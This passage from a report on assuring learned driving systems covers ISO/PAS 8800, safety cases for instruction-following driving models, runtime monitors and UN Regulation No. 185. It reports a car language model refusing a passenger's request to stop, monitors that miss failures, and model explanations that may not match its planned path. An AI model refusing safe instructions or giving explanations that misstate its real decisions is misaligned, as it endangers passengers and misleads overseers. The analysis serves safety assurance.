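Feakins and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of assurance. Upstream, an AI company develops a general-purpose model and controls its data and training. Downstream, a carmaker puts the model into a particular vehicle and has to show that the result is safe. The refusal to stop originated upstream but became dangerous only downstream. In its few short sections on value alignment, ISO/PAS 8800 suggests methods that are not all available to a carmaker that buys its model:

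| Method | What a carmaker can do with a bought-in model |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Search for dangerous responses in its own vehicle |
| Ethical framework | Use a published framework to argue that the system is ethically acceptable |
| Value specification | Tell the model in plain text how to behave, which nobody has yet shown to be reliable in safety-critical use |
| Reward modelling | Very little, because this costly form of training generally takes place upstream |
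| Robustness testing | Vary the inputs for a well-defined task and check the responses |

The team drew a safety argument about delayed steering, with one branch for misalignment and one for latency, and found both branches incomplete. For example, the misalignment branch needs a safety monitor, but it is still unclear how one would work.

A fairly simple partial answer for "Stop here please" would be for a carmaker to have a conventional program handle the request without the language model, since Talk2Drive's keyword rule correctly interpreted it as a command to stop. It would be unwise to use that rule for every request, because it also turned "Please speed up" into a lane change. Even when the rule interprets a request to stop correctly, stopping can be dangerous in the middle of a motorway.

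The same division of responsibility applies to models built for driving. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company wants to supply one general model to many manufacturers. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for links between safety requirements and training data, and a carmaker that uses such a model has to rely on its supplier for them. If several brands use the same model, its weaknesses affect all of them.

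Even when a model's weights are public, a carmaker may be unable to inspect most of its training data. KE:SAI points out that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but not its 80,000 hours of training data. NVIDIA's public dataset includes some of that data but contains only 1,727 hours, so a carmaker can inspect at most about 2% of what the model learned from. It could search that part for construction workers, whom SMIRK's monitor often rejected, but it would have to rely on the supplier's account of the rest.

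### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

A passenger's instruction can create a hazard even if the car perceives the road perfectly. Yu and colleagues give the example of a car that reverses on request without properly checking who is behind it. Instructions to overtake, accelerate or turn can be just as dangerous at the wrong moment. The team developed safety case patterns for such hazards and applied them to SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator.

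They began with a hazard analysis of five functions, one of which is to reject dangerous instructions. They combined these with nine driving situations and asked what would happen if each function failed. They then added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. In outline, the part of the argument about instructions looks like this:

- Claim: SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
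  - Context: it drives in CARLA with a camera as its sensor, and other road users behave randomly.
  - Sub-claim: it rejects dangerous instructions.
    - Further sub-claims cover situations such as intersections, lane changes and reversing.
  - Sub-claim: it accepts safe instructions.
    - Further sub-claims again cover the individual situations.

The same words can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so it makes sense to divide the argument by situation. But the second sub-claim needs a better justification. The team wants SimLingo to accept safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. They do not rate safe events for risk, although refusing a harmless instruction can be dangerous, for example if a passenger asks the car to stop for a child it has not detected.

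The team evaluated the patterns only by building this one safety case and did not measure how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction. The case therefore shows what developers would have to prove, but it does not establish that SimLingo is safe. As with Waymo's closed lanes, showing that the system fails at most once in 1,000 instructions would require about 3,000 varied instructions without a failure. A separate claim for each of the nine situations would require about 27,000.

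### A monitor around the learned driver

One proposed answer is to let the network drive while a separate monitor checks it. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in CARLA. The monitor's rule requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of images while a pedestrian is within 30 metres. They wrote the rule in a formal language for statements about time, and a program generated the monitor from it.

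In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently classified a person as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian a statue. That rule works in a simulator, where the true label of every object is available, but on the road the monitor would need a second way of recognising people.

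This kind of monitor also needs a detector's output, which a pure end-to-end model does not supply. Without it, the monitor can still check whether the proposed path would make the car skid or speed, but it needs its own perception of the road to check whether the path is clear.

Waymo's cars have such a monitor, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The monitor is itself based on AI, so it needs its own dependability argument. It may also be less independent than Waymo says. In Waymo's 2025 description, the decoder that generates the path also outputs signals for checking it. If the monitor relies heavily on those signals, it could miss a pedestrian whom the decoder misses.

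In NVIDIA's design for cars, a conventional system and a reasoning model each propose a path, and another layer chooses between them. This helps if the conventional system is safe enough on its own and the layer chooses reliably. But developers add the reasoning model for situations that the conventional system handles badly, where the conventional path is a poor standard for judging the reasoning model's path.

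### Outputs that people can read

Developers can also train a network to output what it detects in addition to driving. Waymo's model outputs objects and road features, and Tesla has a method for reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. Such outputs restore part of the dependability argument, because engineers can measure how often a pedestrian is missing from them. However, a network may list a pedestrian correctly and still produce a path that does not account for them, so developers need evidence that the path depends on the list.

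NVIDIA offers written reasoning as a way to move beyond "black-box" planning. For example, its Alpamayo 2 Super model might write that it is slowing down for a cyclist. But according to NVIDIA, the part of the model that plans the path works from an internal representation and not only from this text, so the explanation could sound reasonable and still be wrong. A simple program could compare the text with the planned path and raise an alarm if the text describes a stop while the path continues. It would not detect the error if both left out the same cyclist.

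Engineers can test the connection more directly by removing the cyclist from a simulated scene. If the explanation is right and there is no other reason to slow down, the car should no longer do so. They would have to repeat the test with the distilled model that drives the car, since it may have learned to imitate the teacher model's explanations better than its decisions.

### Causal world models

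Removing the cyclist is an intervention, and causal world models are meant to reason about interventions. A world model is a system's internal representation for predicting how its surroundings will change. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that today's world models mostly learn which things occur together, whereas a safety argument often requires knowing what would happen if conditions changed.

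The difference can be large. In an invented example, a company sends its cars mainly to quiet roads when it is foggy:

| | Failures per million km on quiet roads | Failures per million km on busy roads | Share of distance on busy roads | Failures per million km overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1 | 4 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Fog | 2 | 12 | 5% | 2.5 |

The overall rates are equal, so a model that learned only from these would treat fog as harmless. To find out what fog does to a car on its usual mix of roads, engineers have to keep that mix fixed:

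rate(do(fog)) = Σ rate(fog, r) P(r)

Here r is the type of road, P(r) is its usual share of the distance, and "do" means that fog arrives without changing where the cars drive. The result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 failures per million km, almost three times the rate in clear weather.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes models that combine such causal links with probabilities and fixed rules. The models describe the conditions in which a system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and machines can check. Engineers would use them to analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor the car while it drives. Examples from automated driving illustrate the method but do not show that it prevents crashes.

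Such a model describes the conditions around the learned driver but does not make the network easier to understand. Its results also depend on engineers including the right causes. If they had left out the type of road in the fog example, the model would have been as falsely reassuring as the overall rates. The car also has to measure the conditions in the model during a drive. If visibility is one of them, the car must detect when it has become poor. Tesla's camera software failed to do this in time in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

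## UN Regulation No. 185, which requires a safety case for automated driving

The engineering standards are voluntary on their own, and Waymo keeps its completed safety case private. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules that require manufacturers to present a safety case to an authority, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), which have nearly the same technical requirements but very different legal force.

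### Who is bound, and from when

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties also include the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to make it national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a party that cannot adopt the text should send the UN forum a written explanation.

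The second text exists mainly because of the United States. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the United States urged the forum's working party not to start a process that would exclude it, Canada and China, and offered to sponsor a global regulation.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound. GTR 26 has no comparable date for taking effect.

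The rules cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles with systems at SAE Level 3 or above. They leave out driver assistance because a human remains responsible for the driving, and UN Regulation No. 171 already covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Tesla's FSD handles city streets much as a robotaxi does, but it falls under Regulation No. 171 as long as a driver supervises it.

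### Where the idea of a required argument came from

Other industries have required safety cases for decades. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. For vehicles without a human driver, the first standard built around a safety case was UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020. The standard is voluntary. It lists the topics a safety case has to cover and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark. Developers who follow it are expected to argue that their machine learning training and test data are adequate and that a retrained model is still safe.

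The EU made a similar argument part of type approval in 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles and combines performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. According to its recitals, the manufacturer also has to demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life, because automated driving is so complex. Like the UN texts, it regulates the driving system as a whole.

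ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives developers guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and 4 systems. It replaced a 2020 report that had an annex on deep neural networks. The detailed guidance on learned components is now in ISO/PAS 8800.

### What manufacturers submit and what authorities can check

The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that Regulation No. 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The table follows the January draft as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it. The drafting group later accepted mostly minor amendments.

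| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving performance | An explanation of what a competent and careful driver would achieve, and evidence that the system matches it | Question the comparison and ask for demonstrations |
| Safety management system | Documented processes for development, production and use, with periodic audits | Audit the processes |
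| Credible tests | Evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, and the limits of each | Judge whether the test environments are suitable, and require more tests |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain | Review the argument, run its own tests and, under type approval, refuse the system |
| Monitoring in use | Reports of serious events and regular reports on trends | Compare events on the road with the safety case |
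| Data recording | A protected recorder, with data in standard formats and help in interpreting them | Read the data after an event |

A regulator's power to refuse a system depends on the country's legal system. Under Regulation No. 185, a system without approval cannot be sold as an approved type. GTR 26 also provides for an assessment, but in a country with self-certification, the regulator would first have to be given the authority to carry it out.

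According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. As a result, a manufacturer could have a duty that no authority is clearly told to check.

### A competent and careful driver as the measure

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Some rules are absolute, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. It must also obey traffic rules, respond to relevant objects and reach a safer state when it cannot continue. Sidley notes that none of these requirements is quantified.

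GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the accompanying guidance document, lets manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would do, but they have to explain how they did it. They may use statistics on real drivers, a model of a reference driver, rules for good behaviour or a combination.

Whether a system is compared with average or careful drivers can decide the result. Suppose drivers overall have two injury crashes per million kilometres, and that drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover 5% of the distance but account for 30% of the crashes. The remaining, careful drivers then have 2 × 0.7 / 0.95, or about 1.5 crashes per million kilometres. A system with 1.8 would crash 10% less often than the average driver but over 20% more often than the careful one. Statistics on careful drivers would fit the regulation better, but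 as Waymo found, nobody knows how far such drivers travel.

A reference driver model avoids that problem because it is applied to one situation at a time. For example, a driver travelling at 50 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in time if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, but hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h if the distance is 20 metres. An automated system would have to avoid a collision in the first case and do no worse than the driver in the second.

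But a comparison that starts when the child steps out, with the car at 50 km/h, does not penalise a system for failing to slow earlier. A careful driver who saw children playing near the kerb might already have slowed to 40 km/h, and would then just be able to stop within 20 metres. ETSC raised this concern about a draft EU act, which required anticipatory behaviour but did not make it an explicit part of the assessment.

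Level 3 systems may hand control back to a person who was doing something else. Under the present text, one criterion for whether this person is ready is whether they are looking at the relevant part of the road. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC also want to require that the person be physically able to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transition. They also want the car to suspend any films or other activities it provides as soon as the handover begins. These additions seem well founded, because some drivers in the test-track study of supervised driving hit an object they were looking at.

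### Audits, simulators and reports from the road

Auditing a manufacturer's processes makes sense because some failures begin in the organisation. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had no formal safety plan and rarely checked the recordings of its operators. An auditor could have found both problems without understanding the software. Under proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would verify that a company's safety policy defines its objectives and responsibilities, recognises the risks and describes how employees are involved in safety. A company with a good policy can still build a poor pedestrian detector, so the audit supports the safety case but does not replace it.

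Very similar scenarios can give different results in two simulators, a problem SMIRK's developers also faced. The rules on test environments address this by requiring manufacturers to show how far they can rely on their simulations and to combine them with track and road tests. For example, if a simulator predicted that a car would stop 3 metres before a dummy, but the car stopped only 1 metre before it on the track, the simulator would be 2 metres too optimistic. Another 10,000 simulated runs would not correct that error, so the manufacturer would have to explain it or allow for it in every result.

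The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, considers these rules far too detailed because they extend to the qualifications of individual simulation staff. It would rather have authorities judge the simulation's results. Its objection to the staff records is reasonable, but an authority can judge those results only where it also has measurements from the track or road.

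Once the cars are in use, manufacturers must quickly notify authorities of critical events and periodically report broader trends. The Alliance objects that "medical attention" for an injury could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy, and that an automated car can need a tow truck after a minor bump damages a sensor. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants manufacturers to also report whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the system drove.

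Regulators also need warnings from events in which nobody was hurt. The European Commission presented research on such warnings in October 2026, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that in about 88% of random pairs of one crash and one normal drive, the crash scored as more dangerous. This measure is useful for spotting a trend, but most of its alarms would be false because normal drives are far more common than crashes.

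The first version of the regulation says little about remote staff. A list of future topics on GlobalAutoRegs includes remote assistance among the items the original texts do not address. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus while children were boarding because a remote employee gave it a wrong answer. Under the new rules, a manufacturer's safety case would presumably have to cover such errors because they affect the risk, but the authority has no specific requirement to check it against. Britain has proposed defining the types of remote support first and then considering what a car must do when expected help does not arrive.

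### Learned components and software updates

The UN rules apply to both learned and programmed software. They set no minimum detection rate and do not prescribe a technology, so a manufacturer may use separate modules or a single network. For a system like SMIRK, an authority could use the safety case to ask why detecting 93% of pedestrians was enough and why the training images contained nobody in work clothes, questions that a numerical limit would not require it to ask.

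The industry was concerned even about a general statement on artificial intelligence in the draft. A month before the working party approved the text, CLEPA and OICA, the associations of suppliers and carmakers, asked in *ADS* (2025) for the statement to be clarified.

End-to-end models are now on the agenda. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that such systems can respond more flexibly and need less detailed maps. It also listed known difficulties, including that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. The required data recorder will not solve that problem by itself, because it can record the car's actions but not the reasons for them. Japan proposes to identify the issues and discuss whether they call for special requirements before considering amendments.

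Model updates raise a more immediate problem. A UN paper on AI, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, assumes that regulated safety systems do not learn while driving. Each retrained version must be validated, verified and assessed again before the manufacturer installs it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through an audited management system covering data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates.

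The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer reassesses every new model and the authority audits how it does so. The manufacturer would then decide which changes are too small to show anyone outside the company. Waymo's new prediction method of August 2025 illustrates the danger, because its developers would probably not have classified it as a change to how the cars behave at school buses. The drafting group has left thresholds for updates for later work. A sensible threshold would depend on how much the update changes the whole car's behaviour in a fixed set of dangerous situations, because the size of a change to the code or the weights is a poor guide to its effect.

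Britain and its approval authority have considered approving a supplier's driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do for parts such as lights and tyres. A company like Wayve would then not have to repeat the same assessment for every carmaker. But the paper warns that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A network tested behind one windscreen may perform differently behind another, so the paper is right to suggest that validation should still take place in the vehicle.

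### The EU AI Act, China and the United States

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not directly fill the gap for learned components. It sets detailed duties for high-risk AI, including rules on training data, records and human oversight, but Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from nearly all of them. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, so binding requirements for a car's training data would reach manufacturers through type approval. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model to a carmaker still has duties under the Act, but meeting them does not show that the model is suitable for steering.

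China has set more fixed requirements. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to Levels 3 and 4, from 1 July 2027 for new types of vehicle and from 1 July 2028 for all types. If a Level 3 user does not take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes and must try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, and the user can switch the system on again only after restarting the vehicle. A tester can stage a failed handover and check each of these actions. China's representative at the UN described the national rule as based on the draft of GTR 26 with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)), so a country can start from the UN template and still add pass-or-fail tests.

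The United States supported GTR 26 but has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. Sidley says the country "almost certainly will not" adopt the UN text as law. American safety standards have to be objective so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether a car complies, which is hard to do with a requirement like "competent and careful". NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026.

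Congress is considering a broader law, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's powers and replace many state rules. In *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce* (Brooks, 2026), a consumer group criticised an early draft because it would have allowed companies to put vehicles on the market without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. Without such an evaluation, state permits like California's matter more.

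### Whether an authority can reject a persuasive document

Few people in this debate oppose safety cases altogether. The Alliance supports them as a way to demonstrate that a system is free from unreasonable risk, and wants regulators to set the objectives and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. This flexibility has an advantage for learned components. If an authority published 100 fixed test scenarios, developers could train a network until it passed all of them, and the results would be weak evidence of how it performs in any other scenario. A safety case has to cover every reasonably foreseeable situation in the operational design domain, including ones that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

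The Alliance also complains that the text does not specify how many scenarios are enough. This follows from the flexibility the Alliance asks for. Regulators could give manufacturers certainty with a fixed list, but that would mean returning to the 100 scenarios.

Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. It asks that the regulator or an independent expert evaluate safety cases, and that they supplement enforceable standards rather than replace them.

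In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had therefore missed serious fire hazards. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for supporting evidence, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. The same bias can affect an assessor whose only evidence is what a well-organised safety case contains.

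The Alliance and Consumer Reports come closest to agreeing on the assessors' abilities. The Alliance says that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires, so regulators should audit documents and concentrate on problems after the cars are on the road. Consumer Reports would add independent experts before deployment. Its proposal follows better from the Alliance's premise, because if authorities cannot yet tell a sound argument from a persuasive one, a lighter check before deployment leaves the public exposed to flaws that are discovered only on the road.

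Manufacturers must obtain an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance notes that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance prefers internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, partly to protect trade secrets. That may be adequate for most of the review, because a company's own engineers know where to look, and an outside reviewer whom the company selects and pays is not fully independent either. But internal reviewers cannot replace an authority that can refuse approval.

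Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a weak authority in one country affects the others. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for an authority's competence also apply to countries that accept an approval granted elsewhere. Britain answered that they apply only to the country that grants it. This is reasonable because repeating the assessment in every country would be wasteful, but a manufacturer could apply where it expects the least demanding assessment. ETSC wants more than an audit before approved cars cross borders, including drives in the other countries to check that the cars follow local traffic rules.

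The authority's own tests could be a strong remedy if it first uses the safety case to find where the system might fail. Suppose a detector misses one in ten people in work clothes but almost nobody else, and one pedestrian in 100 wears them. If the authority tests 20 random pedestrians, it has about a 2% chance of seeing a failure. If it notices in the safety case that the training data lack construction workers and tests 20 different workers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

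To assess a safety case, the authority needs engineers who know how learned components fail, and the rules are arriving before much of the support. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the official guidance, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. The guidance will explain the requirements without adding any. A new workshop where authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules first met on 15 October 2026. The drafting group also plans at least two rounds of amendments. It will be hard to tell how demanding the requirement is until authorities have refused or sent back a few safety cases.
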